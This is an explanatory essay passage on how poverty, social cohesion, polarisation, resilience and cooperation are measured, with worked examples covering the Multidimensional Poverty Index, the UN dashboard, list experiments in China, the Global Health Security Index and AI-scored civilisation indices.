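National averages don't show whether the same people suffer several deprivations at once. If 30 per cent of a country lacks clean water and 30 per cent lacks schooling, the two groups could be the same people or entirely different ones. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the UN Development Programme and a research centre at Oxford have published since 2010, therefore counts deprivations household by household.

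The global Multidimensional Poverty Index has ten indicators. Nutrition, child deaths, years of schooling and school attendance each have a weight of 1/6. Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and basic possessions each have a weight of 1/18. If the weights of a household's deprivations add up to at least 1/3, everyone in the household counts as poor.

Consider a couple with two children. They are all well fed, no child has died and both children go to school. They have electricity, clean water, a phone and a bicycle. But nobody in the household has completed six years of school, they cook over wood, they share a latrine with neighbours and their floor is bare earth. Their score is

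1/6 + 1/18 + 1/18 + 1/18 = 6/18 = 1/3

so all four of them count as poor. If they get a latrine of their own, the score falls to 5/18 and none of them does.

The national figure is the share of people who are poor, multiplied by the average score among the poor. If 40 per cent are poor and their average score is 0.5, the index is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The index falls when a poor family gets electricity, even if the family remains poor, whereas a headcount of the poor would not change.

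Because of the threshold, however, the family above contributes 6/18 per person to the total before it gets the latrine and nothing afterwards. If a family with a score of 12/18 gets the same latrine, its score falls to 11/18, so the index improves only a sixth as much. A government that wanted a better figure as cheaply as possible would therefore build latrines for people who only just count as poor, much as the head teacher in the earlier example would concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark.

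The global index also can't distinguish between rich countries, since very few Norwegians or Americans would count as poor by these standards. The counting method itself is more flexible, because a country can choose its own indicators and thresholds. In *Beyond GDP*, Alkire, Evans and Foster want the United Nations to adopt a small set of such measures for well-being as well as poverty.

### The UN dashboard

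A UN expert group wants governments to publish a dashboard alongside GDP, and its proposed dashboard includes both approaches. Member states asked for the dashboard in the 2024 Pact for the Future, and the Secretary-General appointed the group in May 2025. The group's report, *Counting What Counts* (May 2026), sets out 31 indicators in four components.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
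| Foundational principles | 5 | Conflict deaths, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, loneliness |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, Multidimensional Poverty Index |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Stock of buildings and machines, trust in other people, natural assets |

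According to UNCTAD's *Counting what counts*, around half of the dashboard's indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015, so countries can start with data they already collect. The group did not agree on a headline indicator to go with the dashboard.

The UN High-Level Expert Group decided that its dashboard should measure only outcomes. The dashboard includes how many children can read, for example, but not what the government spends on schools. The group explains that this makes the dashboard easier to interpret. It also prevents a ministry from looking good by raising its spending without teaching anyone anything. The drawback is delay, since a government that trains more teachers this year may wait a decade for better results among school leavers, and voters will have judged it by then. One of the group's indicators, the share of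 rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road, does not quite fit the outcomes-only rule.

The group acknowledges that the data have gaps and that several indicators lag by two to four years on average. In early 2026, the latest figures for fine-particle air pollution in cities were from 2019, and those for the biodiversity index were from 2014. Only 26 per cent of countries produce figures on whether people feel safe walking alone after dark, and 18 per cent on satisfaction with public services. Only a third of countries in conflict produce figures on conflict deaths, the dashboard's sole indicator of peace. The group classifies 20 of the 31 indicators as having both an agreed method and reasonably wide coverage, and the other 11 as having a method but no regular production. The 20 include the biodiversity index, so indicators in this category can still be out of date.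 The group suggests filling gaps with satellite and mobile phone data, and with AI-assisted data processing.

Life satisfaction data are widely available only because Gallup asks about it in more than 140 countries. The group wants governments to run their own surveys and rely less on a private company. Larger official samples would make the figures more precise, but the governments being judged would then be collecting the data themselves, which is risky if aid or prestige comes to depend on the results.

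### Where the talks stood in late 2026

The report has no force until governments act on it. UN members began talks on 7 May 2026, led by Guyana and Spain. Most of the countries that spoke welcomed the report in general terms, but an automatic transcript published by the United Nations also records sharp reservations. Russia objected to subjective metrics, which it said left much room for interpretation and could make countries lose access to finance. China wanted to prioritise "objective and quantifiable indicators" and asked that they draw on authoritative data, such as UN and official government statistics. Pakistan complained that conflict deaths were too narrow a measure of peace, and asked how the indicators would be weighted if they came to influence development finance.

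Russia and China are right that a question about feelings is easier to dispute than a count of deaths. But life satisfaction is one of the few indicators on the dashboard whose figures don't currently come from governments, so excluding it would remove an independent check.

In September Spain circulated a paper, based on more than 160 submissions, that favoured a limited set of comparable indicators with room for national additions. Malaysia has since replaced Guyana as Spain's partner in leading the talks. According to the United Nations (2026), the two countries issued a roadmap in November for consultations, followed by negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Mexico has already mapped 21 of the 31 indicators, and UNCTAD is piloting the dashboard at country level. The expert group wants every government to set up a national version by 2027.

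## Measuring the coherence of a society

The UN dashboard includes loneliness and trust in other people, both of which are relevant to whether a society is cohesive. People use "coherence" to mean at least three things: *social cohesion*, which is the trust, belonging and personal ties that connect people; agreement in values or politics; and *policy coherence*, which means that a government's policies do not work against each other.

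A society can have any one kind of coherence without the others. Neighbours who vote for opposing parties may still look after each other's children, and a government may coordinate its ministries well in a country where strangers distrust each other.

### Social cohesion

The Bertelsmann Foundation, a German think tank, publishes the Social Cohesion Radar, one of the more detailed measures. It scores nine aspects of cohesion, mainly from survey answers, and averages them on a scale from 0 to 100. The wording of the questions varies between editions, but they typically cover the following.

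| Aspect | What a typical question asks |
|---|---|
| Social networks | Whether you have friends or relatives to rely on |
| Trust in people | Whether most people can be trusted |
| Acceptance of diversity | Whether you would mind neighbours of another religion or origin |
| Identification | How attached you feel to your country |
| Trust in institutions | How much confidence you have in the courts, police and parliament |
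| Perception of fairness | Whether you get your fair share |
| Solidarity | Whether you give money or time to help others |
| Respect for social rules | Whether cheating on taxes is ever justified |
| Civic participation | Whether you vote, volunteer or sign petitions |

Anyone with the survey data can recompute such an index, but a higher score may not always be better. The score falls when people lose confidence in a corrupt court, even though they have judged the court correctly. Because the index is an average, a rise in national feeling can also offset a fall in the acceptance of minorities.

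### Polarisation

Agreement is easiest to measure through its opposite. In *On the Measurement of Polarization* (1994), the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed a formula that many later researchers have adapted. Leaving out a constant that only sets the scale, it is

P = Σᵢ Σⱼ πᵢ^(1+α) × πⱼ × |yᵢ − yⱼ|

Here πᵢ is the share of people in group i and yᵢ is the group's position, such as its place on a political scale from 0 to 10. The formula multiplies the sizes of each pair of groups by the distance between them and adds up the results. The exponent α, which lies between 0 and about 1.6, gives extra weight to large groups. Esteban and Ray reasoned that people are more likely to clash when they feel distant from others and have many allies who think as they do.

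Suppose that in one town half the people stand at 2 and half at 8. In another, a fifth of the people stand at each of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. With α = 1, the results are

First town: 2 × (0.5² × 0.5 × 6) = 1.5

Second town: 0.2² × 0.2 × 80 = 0.64

The 80 is the sum of the distances between all the groups, counting each pair in both directions. The average distance between two people drawn at random is slightly larger in the second town (3.2) than in the first (3.0). But the first town is more than twice as polarised, because it consists of two large camps.

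P is zero if everyone stands at 5, but it is also zero if everyone only claims to, so the measure depends on honest answers.

### Policy coherence

The UN measures policy coherence with indicator 17.14.1 of the Sustainable Development Goals. Governments report on eight kinds of mechanism, including political commitment at the top, coordination between ministries, public participation and alignment between national and local government. Each is worth up to 10 points, and the final score is the percentage of the 80 possible points.

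The indicator measures the mechanisms for making policies consistent, which are easier to observe than consistency itself. A government could score well while one ministry subsidises diesel and another pays people to buy electric cars. Governments also supply the answers themselves. Dictators can coordinate ministries too, so a high score is weak evidence of cohesion.

### The CAMS framework

One attempt to score the coherence of a whole civilisation with a single number is CAMS (Complex Adaptive Model State). McKern (2026), a retired public servant and IT specialist from Sydney, publishes it on the website Neural Nations, with downloadable data on 38 societies. CAMS divides every society into eight functions, or "nodes": executive, military, shared beliefs, records, property owners, skilled professions, labour and trade.

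According to Neural Nations' *Explore CAMS in Action*, several language models rate each node from 1 to 10 for coherence, capacity, stress and abstraction (roughly, the ability to think and plan long term). *CAMS Framework*, a description of the method, defines coherence as social unity, institutional alignment and cultural integration together. One number therefore covers all three, and there is no rule for scoring a node that is strong on one and weak on another. The project's fuller documentation doesn't describe what separates a 4 from a 7 either.

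The formulas also differ between versions. Take a node with coherence 8, capacity 7, stress 5 and abstraction 6. The documentation, *CAMS Framework*, adds coherence, capacity and abstraction and subtracts stress, which gives 16. Neural Nations' *The CAMS Model*, which describes version 2.3, counts only half of abstraction, which gives 13. *CAMS Framework* also states that stress is usually a negative number, and subtracting −5 would raise its result to 26. In *The CAMS Project*, McKern (2026) recounts finding this problem in November 2025, when stress appeared to go with better health. McKern treats it as an encoding issue, not a flaw in the framework.

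The health formula in the documentation doesn't fit the categories listed there. "Fragile" societies are listed as having coherence of 8–9, capacity of 7–8 and a health index of 10–14, but if every node scored 8 for coherence and 7 for capacity, the formula would give about 56. An unsigned assessment, *CAMS Framework Validation*, uses yet another health formula and claims 87 per cent accuracy across 150 historical cases, which it does not list.

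The published results are nevertheless definite. For 2025, McKern (2026) gives China 92 per cent health and less than a 1 per cent chance of a crisis within ten years. The United States gets 28 per cent health and a 74 per cent chance of a crisis.

The best evidence for CAMS is a test of whether different AI systems give similar scores. McKern (2026), in *Cross-LLM Structural Concordance in CAMS Datasets*, compared Gemini, Grok and GPT-4 in 14 pairings covering ten societies. The correlation for coherence over time averaged 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of this correlation reflects agreement about long trends. Gemini and Grok agreed in only 41.5 per cent of years on whether Norway had improved or deteriorated. Of the years that either Gemini or GPT-4 marked as a crisis for China, both marked only 11 per cent.

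McKern concedes that the systems learned from overlapping texts, so their agreement does not show that they are right, and that the framework needs testing against outside data such as mortality or trade. Historical cases can't easily provide a fair test. Neural Nations' *CAMS Research Diary* describes the scorers as blind to each society's fate, but a language model asked to rate Rome in 470 was almost certainly trained on accounts of Rome's fall.

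An outsider can therefore download the scores and repeat the arithmetic for a given version. To regenerate the scores, they would need the same instructions and models. Even then, they would have no independent standard for deciding which score was correct.

### The Civilizational Balancing Index

A second self-published proposal relies on existing statistics instead. According to the CBI Project's *Civilizational Balancing Index*, the aim is to capture how societies keep their coherence under stress while leaving room for innovation. Couto, in *A Functional Theory of Civilization*, gives each country a score from 0 to 100 for "uncertainty absorption" (U), roughly its ability to keep order, and another for "emergence capacity" (E), its ability to produce new things. The index is

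CBI = (U × E ÷ 100) × (1 − |U − E| ÷ 100)

The second bracket lowers the result when U and E are far apart. In *India vs China*, Couto (2026) puts China at about 84 for U and 72 for E, which gives 60.5 × 0.88, or about 53.

An outsider can check that calculation but not the 84. Couto names the data sources and gives security about 40 per cent of the weight in U. Four other components, including social cohesion, share the rest, but the essay does not state their individual weights or how to convert data such as a homicide rate into a score out of 100. Security includes both homicide rates and an inverted Global Peace Index, which already contains homicide, so homicide is counted twice. The index also includes arms exports, so Norway's exports would reduce its measured ability to absorb uncertainty.

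Couto wants the index to penalise "overcontrol", in which order stifles novelty, but the formula does this only weakly at high scores. If China's U rose from 84 to 100 while E stayed at 72, the index would fall by less than 1.5 points.

### When people hide what they think

Enforced uniformity can look like coherence. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran analysed *preference falsification*, which means misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. People who dislike a government may praise it in public because they fear punishment or disapproval. Each person then hears the others' praise and overestimates how many of them mean it.

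Kuran's theory also explains why apparently solid governments can fall suddenly. Suppose ten people all secretly oppose their government, and each will protest once a certain number of others are protesting. If those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the first person protests alone. But if one of the people who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, that person joins the first, a third person joins them, and soon all ten are protesting. A pollster who asked direct questions beforehand would have found nine supporters out of ten in both cases.

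In May 1989, East German officials announced that almost 99 per cent of voters had backed the official list in local elections. They had falsified the count, and many voters had approved the list under pressure. The Berlin Wall opened six months later, and in the free election of March 1990 the ruling party's successor won about 16 per cent. In a later survey that Kuran cites, 76 per cent of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

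### Reported support for the government in China

Researchers can estimate how much people hide with a *list experiment*. For *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 people in China online in 2018. They asked one randomly chosen group how many of four items they trusted (neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police). Another group saw the same list with the central government added. Respondents gave only a number, so nobody had to reveal an opinion of the government. If the first group trusted 2.00 items on average and the second 2.77, the difference would suggest that about 77 per cent of people trust the government.

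The table compares direct questions with list experiments in three sets of surveys. The first row covers a nationally representative survey by the political scientist Wenfang Tang, which Nicholson and Huang summarise.

| Survey | Statement or institution | Asked directly | By list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face, 2012–13 | Trust in central government | 92% | 88% |
| Online, 2018 | Trust in central government | 90.4% | 76.7% |
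| Online, 2018 | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67.0% |
| Online, June 2020 | Support for Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
| Online, June 2020 | China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

The 2020 researchers repeated their survey that November with new respondents and got similar results. Each round had about 2,000 people, with quotas to match the census for age, sex, income and province. When asked directly, only 8 per cent of those unwilling to protest gave fear as the reason. In the list experiment, nearly 40 per cent of respondents indicated that fear kept them from protesting.

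These figures could still overstate support, since people who worry about online surveillance may not trust the list format either. They could also understate it, because the format itself can lower the estimate, a problem Gehlbach, Frye and colleagues call "artificial deflation" in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars of the post-Soviet region, describes a check in Russia that used Fidel Castro, about whom Russians had little reason to lie. The list put his support nine points below the 60 per cent who backed him when asked directly. If the same error applied in China, the 2018 gap for the central government would shrink from almost 14 points to about 5, while the 2020 gap for Xi would remain at 15 points or more. The Russian figure may not carry over to China, but it makes the exact size of the inflation there uncertain.

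Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, replies that even the corrected figures are higher than support for government in Norway (59 per cent) or the United States (33 per cent). He is right that the list experiments mostly find majority support in China. The comparison with democracies is weaker, because a Norwegian opposition voter can say she distrusts the government and still support the system that lets her replace it. Nicholson and Huang also found limits to Chinese support. When asked directly, 59.6 per cent of those with an opinion backed removing the presidential term limit, but the list estimate was about 37 per cent.

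An index can't correct for exaggerated trust by taking a fixed number of points off China's score. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes exaggerated their trust in government while people with low incomes did not. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) shows how such differences can mislead researchers about causes. When asked directly, Chinese people who benefited from wider social welfare reported more trust in local officials. In a list experiment, the relationship disappeared or reversed.

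### Trust in the comparison countries

Questions about other people are less politically dangerous than questions about leaders. The World Values Survey and its European partner survey ask whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful. Researchers call the first answer *generalised trust*. The trust figures below are rounded and come from the 2017–22 surveys.

| Country | Say most people can be trusted | GDP per person (US$) | Peace rank, of 163 |
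|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 72% | 87,000 | 33 |
| China | 64% | 13,000 | 118 |
| United States | 37% | 86,000 | 134 |
| Malaysia | 20% | 12,000 | 12 |

Trust adds information that the other two measures lack. Norway and the United States have almost the same income per person, as do China and Malaysia, but the countries in each pair differ by at least 35 points on trust. Malaysia is the most peaceful of the four and the least trusting, so low violence evidently does not require much trust in strangers, at least as this question measures it.

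China's figure may overstate trust in strangers even if people answered honestly. In *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (2011), Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel compared the standard question with others about specific groups, such as neighbours and people one meets for the first time. They found that respondents in China and other countries with a Confucian tradition tended to take "most people" to mean a narrower circle. The gap between China and the United States in trust towards strangers is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, and could even be reversed. A test of what people do with a stranger's money would help to settle this, because it doesn't depend on how they read the question.

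### Counting dissent as part of cohesion

Defenders of cohesion measures can answer the objection about enforced uniformity by defining a cohesive society as one where people form ties voluntarily and stay together while disagreeing openly. The Social Cohesion Radar partly does this by including acceptance of diversity and civic participation. East Germany in early 1989 would have scored badly on this definition because the state suppressed independent associations, even though its election results suggested near-unanimity.

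One can try this on the comparison countries by combining trust with the scores of Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties out of 100. In its 2025 edition, Freedom House gave Norway 99, the United States 84, Malaysia 53 and China 9. These scores also cover elections and the courts, so they are only a rough proxy for tolerated dissent. The simple average of trust and freedom is about 86 for Norway, about 61 for the United States and about 36 for both China and Malaysia. China's high trust makes up for its near-absence of political freedom, so a simple average does not fully answer the objection.

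Multiplying the two percentages instead gives Norway 71, the United States 31, Malaysia 11 and China 6. A very low score on either measure now makes the result low, as the new definition requires.

Under the new definition, free countries score as more cohesive partly because they are free, so researchers can't use the same score to test whether freedom helps a society hold together. To test that, they would need to measure trust, voluntary ties and political freedom separately and compare them with something else, such as how well the society withstood a war or a financial crisis. Even correctly identifying enforced unity may not help much with prediction, since the Soviet Union suppressed dissent for about seventy years before it broke up.

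## Measuring resilience

A society's resilience includes how well it withstands a war or a financial crisis. Researchers use the word both for recovering from a shock and for surviving one without becoming a different kind of society, and a society can do one without the other.

### Recovery and persistence

The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished resilience from stability for plants and animals in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973). Ecologists had previously called both properties stability, according to Psych Safety's summary of the paper. Holling kept "stability" for a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. He used "resilience" for persistence, meaning how much disturbance a system can absorb while keeping the same basic relationships among its parts.

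One of his examples was the forests of eastern Canada, where an insect called the spruce budworm multiplies every few decades and kills most of the mature fir trees. The numbers of insects and trees swing widely, so the forest is unstable. But the same mix of species has grown back for centuries, so it is resilient. A lake can be stable but not resilient. It may clear after each small dose of farm fertiliser until one more dose turns it green with algae, and then stay green even after the farmers stop.

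Engineers and disaster planners usually use "resilience" to mean a return to normal, which is close to what Holling called stability. A heavily indebted country may recover from every small banking scare, yet one large default could still cause a collapse that brings down its political system. A score based only on past recoveries would rate that country highly.

### Adding up the loss

The best-known formula for recovery comes from earthquake research. Bruneau and colleagues (2003) measured the loss of resilience as

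Loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

Q(t) is how well something works at time t, as a percentage of normal. The shock comes at t₀, and performance returns to 100% at t₁. On a graph, the loss is the area between normal and actual performance from t₀ to t₁.

Suppose a storm hits two societies. The first loses 60 per cent of its electricity supply and restores it at a steady pace over 10 weeks. The second loses only 20 per cent but takes 40 weeks. Both areas are triangles, so the losses are

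First society: ½ × 60 × 10 = 300

Second society: ½ × 20 × 40 = 400

A loss of 300 is equivalent to three weeks without any electricity, and a loss of 400 to four weeks. The first society scores better, although its supply fell three times as far.

That verdict may be wrong. If hospitals fail when supply is below half of normal, the first society's hospitals fail for about 12 days and the second's do not fail at all. If harm instead grows with the square of the shortfall, the losses are 12,000 and about 5,300, which reverses the original order.

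The formula also assumes that the old state is the right one to return to. If a society never returns to it, there is no t₁ and the loss keeps growing, even if people prefer the new arrangements. Nobody can compute the loss until the shock has happened, so scoring resilience in advance requires other evidence.

### Scoring resilience before a shock

One approach is to count the resources a society could draw on. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual categories as human, social, financial, natural, physical and political capital. The data come from national accounts, asset registers and household surveys, which most countries already have in some form. The UN dashboard's figure for buildings and machines is one such indicator. The weakness of this approach is that it counts resources a society may fail to use, such as a grain reserve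 that nobody distributes.

The European Commission's resilience dashboards, first published in 2021, combine stocks with other statistics. They contain more than a hundred indicators for EU members, grouped into social and economic, green, digital, and geopolitical dimensions. The Commission separates vulnerabilities, such as dependence on a few foreign suppliers, from capacities that help a country cope. Because the dashboards are built around EU members, they are of little use for ranking the four comparison countries.

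The UN's Multidimensional Vulnerability Index, which the General Assembly backed in 2024, is meant to help vulnerable countries qualify for cheap loans. Many small island states are too rich per head to qualify, yet a hurricane in 2017 did damage in Dominica worth more than twice the country's annual GDP. The index uses 26 indicators of structural vulnerability and lack of structural resilience, and a higher score is worse. "Structural" means largely outside the current government's control. The index is limited to such factors so that a government can't qualify for cheaper loans by governing badly.

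The index combines its parts with a quadratic mean, which squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root. A country with scores of 20 and 80 gets √((20² + 80²) ÷ 2), or about 58, while a country with two scores of 50 gets 50. A severe weakness therefore counts more than it would in a simple average. The index covers only developing countries, so Norway and the United States have no score.

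A checklist records a country's preparations, such as an emergency plan, a trained workforce and a system for reporting outbreaks. Completing it requires documents and people who can judge them. However, a plan that exists on paper may fail in use.

Researchers can also look for statistical warning signs. In theory, the lake that is about to turn green takes longer to clear after each small dose of fertiliser. A simple model of this is

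xₜ₊₁ = a × xₜ + a new random shock

Here xₜ is the distance from normal at time t, and a is the share of a disturbance that remains one period later. After three periods, about 13 per cent of a disturbance remains if a is 0.5, and 73 per cent if a is 0.9. At the higher value, small shocks accumulate, and the variance, a measure of how widely x fluctuates, is about four times as large. An increase in a is therefore a possible sign that a system is losing resilience.

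This method needs long, regular series of measurements, which few societies have for anything except prices and output. Scheffer and colleagues (2021) instead used tree rings from old timbers, which show how much the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest built each year. Recovery from small disturbances slowed before several of their major transformations. But the researchers already knew about the transformations, and a method that works on known collapses may give many false alarms elsewhere. It also cannot warn of an invasion or a new virus, because these can overwhelm a society that was far from any threshold.

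### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was the best natural test of a resilience score, and it began within months of the score's publication. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the Global Health Security Index, which used 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for epidemics. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* reports that the United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while New Zealand was in the middle category with 54.0.

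*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared these scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, so countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. The index had no significant relation with deaths once the model included the share of people aged 65 and over. It also did little to predict how soon a country detected its first case, which depended mainly on air travel from China. Most other published tests also found that the index had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

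These tests were biased against well-prepared countries, which tend to have older populations and to count their dead more completely. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries recorded about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. In the reported figures, a score 10 per cent higher was associated with 3 per cent more deaths. Correcting for incomplete reporting changed this to 7 per cent fewer deaths, and correcting for age as well changed it to 10 per cent fewer. The last estimate covers each country's first 300 days, and its margin of error just reaches zero.

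*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, used *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above that expected in normal times. The researchers divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if COVID-19 had killed each age group at the American rate. Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess mortality was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it. Higher index scores were still associated with lower adjusted mortality when the researchers allowed for income.

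However, the correlation disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead of those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. They point out that the two alternatives rely more heavily on reported deaths. But the American centre had to model deaths in countries with poor records, partly from other facts about those countries, so some of the correlation may come from the model. According to the GHS Index website, the team also included researchers from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organisations that produce the index.

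*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covers only the 59 countries with index scores and complete monthly death records, which avoids most of the modelling. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the relation was mostly no longer significant. Advanced economies averaged 58 on the index and emerging ones 47, so much of the overall pattern was a difference between richer and poorer countries. Splitting 59 countries also leaves small groups, so the analysis could miss a modest effect within them.

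GDP may predict excess mortality about as well as the index does. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found a rank correlation of −0.69 between GDP per person and age-adjusted excess mortality in a selection of countries. That figure is not directly comparable with the −0.39 for the index, because the countries and methods differ. But to show that a preparedness score is useful, one would need to show that it improves on predictions made from income alone.

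The result also depends on timing and geography. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across major EU countries and the United Kingdom, the correlation between the index and death rates was 0.52 early in the pandemic, absent by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality outside islands but had no meaningful relation with it on islands. New Zealand kept deaths low largely by closing its border, an advantage that a checklist of laboratories and plans would not capture.

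On this evidence, the early conclusion that preparation was useless or harmful was probably wrong. Preparation plausibly saved lives, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of wealth and good government. In the 2023 study, the category most strongly related to lower mortality was "risk environment", which includes government effectiveness and public confidence in government. It was also the only category whose relation to mortality held with all three sets of death estimates. The United States ranked 30th of 57 high-income countries in that category and 41st for age-adjusted excess mortality, so it may have had laboratories and plans as good as its score implied but a government that used them badly.

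### Preparedness in the comparison countries

The table gives rounded scores from the 2019 index. The death rates are approximate and are based on deaths governments reported up to the end of 2021.

| Country | Health security score, 2019 | Rank, of 195 | Reported COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 | GDP per person (US$) | Peace rank, of 163 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 84 | 1 | 250 | 86,000 | 134 |
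| Norway | 65 | 16 | 24 | 87,000 | 33 |
| Malaysia | 62 | 18 | 95 | 12,000 | 12 |
| China | 48 | 51 | Under 1 | 13,000 | 118 |

Reported deaths were highest in the country with the highest score and lowest in the country with the lowest. Malaysia scored almost as well as Norway with about a seventh of the income, so the index does not simply track GDP. It also differs sharply from the peace index, in which the United States ranks last of the four countries. *Learning from the past*, a survey of spine surgeons, found similar access to protective equipment in China and the United States, although their scores differ by 35 points.

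China's figure depends heavily on when the count ends. Its government kept the virus out with lockdowns and border controls until December 2022, then abruptly lifted most restrictions. Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 1.9 million more people than normal died in the next two months, with a range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. The central estimate is roughly 130 deaths per 100,000 people, which is about half the American figure for 2020–21 but far above the near-zero toll of the year before.

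### Resilience to risks from AI

Gandhi and colleagues designed the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to apply such indicators to risks from advanced AI. They argue that tests of an AI model show only part of the danger. If a model can help someone attack a hospital's computers, the harm also depends on how well the hospital can defend itself and how quickly it can restore its systems.

The framework sorts indicators into three groups. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions, such as how far people depend on internet banking. *Coping capacity* covers the resources a country can use immediately after a shock, such as security specialists or stocks of medicine. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, such as training and security standards. The prototype deals with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control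 over AI systems but judged that the definitions were not yet good enough.

They tried the prototype on Australia without calculating an overall score. They found it hard to say whether Australia was resilient *enough*, because they had no standard for what was adequate and many of their sources were rankings. Australia ranked second in the world on the part of the Global Health Security Index that covers responsible research with dangerous organisms, but it scored only 50 per cent. It was also in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, yet only 15 per cent of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

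Some of the proxies are loose. The framework uses the number of software developers on GitHub to estimate the supply of cybersecurity professionals, although most developers do other work. The Australian table also includes a B− that the language model Claude gave the national plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents when grading it against a NATO standard. Gandhi and colleagues present the framework as a preliminary input to broader assessments, which seems right, since nobody has yet compared its results with the harm from an actual AI incident.

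In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents (systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks) and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. They count wide deployment as adding to vulnerability, because more people then depend on the technology. Monitoring tools that help users catch failures add to coping capacity. They also warn that talk of resilience can shift responsibility from the companies that create a risk to the people who have to live with it.

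### Shocks too rare to test a score

Critics can object that the shocks people most want to prepare for are too rare to validate any score. Suppose a resilience index implies that one country has a 1 per cent chance of a disastrous breakdown each year and another a 2 per cent chance. The first has a 61 per cent chance of avoiding one for fifty years, and the second a 36 per cent chance. Half a century without a breakdown would therefore be weak evidence for or against the index.

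Pooling countries makes a difference in breakdown rates easier to detect. With fifty countries in each group, we would expect about 25 breakdowns in the first and 50 in the second over the same period, a difference that chance would seldom produce if the events were independent. But wars, pandemics and financial crises often hit many countries together. COVID-19 reached nearly every country, but it was only one kind of shock, and a country that coped well with it might still do badly in a famine.

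Researchers can learn more from frequent small shocks, such as floods and power cuts, by calculating the loss after each one and checking whether the score predicted it. These checks would at least expose a useless index, but they would not show how a society behaves beyond a threshold, as Holling's distinction implies. There can also be no record to check for an existential catastrophe, which permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Scores for extreme shocks therefore depend heavily on theory, and their publishers should give wide ranges.

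### When an oppressive order lasts

Resilience in Holling's sense can also be bad. A famine in North Korea in the 1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and the same family stayed in power with much the same system. Judged by persistence, the political order was highly resilient.

One response is to build values into the definition. The European Commission defines resilience as the ability to cope with challenges and to undergo transitions in a sustainable, fair and democratic way. North Korea would fail this test, but so would any dictatorship that protected its people well from earthquakes. The score would mix judgements about government with judgements about safety.

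It seems better to state what is supposed to be resilient, and for whom. North Korea's loss during the famine was small if Q(t) in Bruneau's formula stands for the government's control of the country, but enormous if it stands for the share of people with enough to eat. East Germany in 1989–90 was closer to the reverse. Its political system disappeared within a year and many of its factories soon closed, but most of its hospitals, schools and power stations kept running.

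## Measuring cooperation

Economists often use *cooperation* to mean that people achieve a joint gain they would miss if each did only what was best for themselves. Hospitals keep running through a crisis partly because staff cooperate in this sense, coming to work even when some would be safer at home. Households also cooperate when they save water in a drought, since each would do better by leaving the saving to its neighbours. The definition excludes ordinary trade such as buying a loaf of bread, where the baker and the customer both gain without giving anything up for the other.

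### The efficiency score

One can measure cooperation as the share of the possible joint gain that a group achieves:

E = (W − U) ÷ (B − U)

W is the group's actual welfare, U is what its welfare would be if everyone pursued their own interests without coordinating, and B is the highest welfare it could attain. A group that gains nothing from cooperation scores 0, and one that gains everything it could scores 1.

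Laboratory researchers often study cooperation with a *public goods game*. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. Contributing a token therefore costs the contributor 0.6 tokens but makes the group 0.6 tokens richer. If nobody contributes, the players keep 20 each and U is 80. If everyone contributes everything, they get 32 each and B is 128.

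Suppose the players contribute 20, 10, 10 and 0. The pot of 40 grows to 64, which gives each of them 16. They finish with 16, 26, 26 and 36, so W is 104 and

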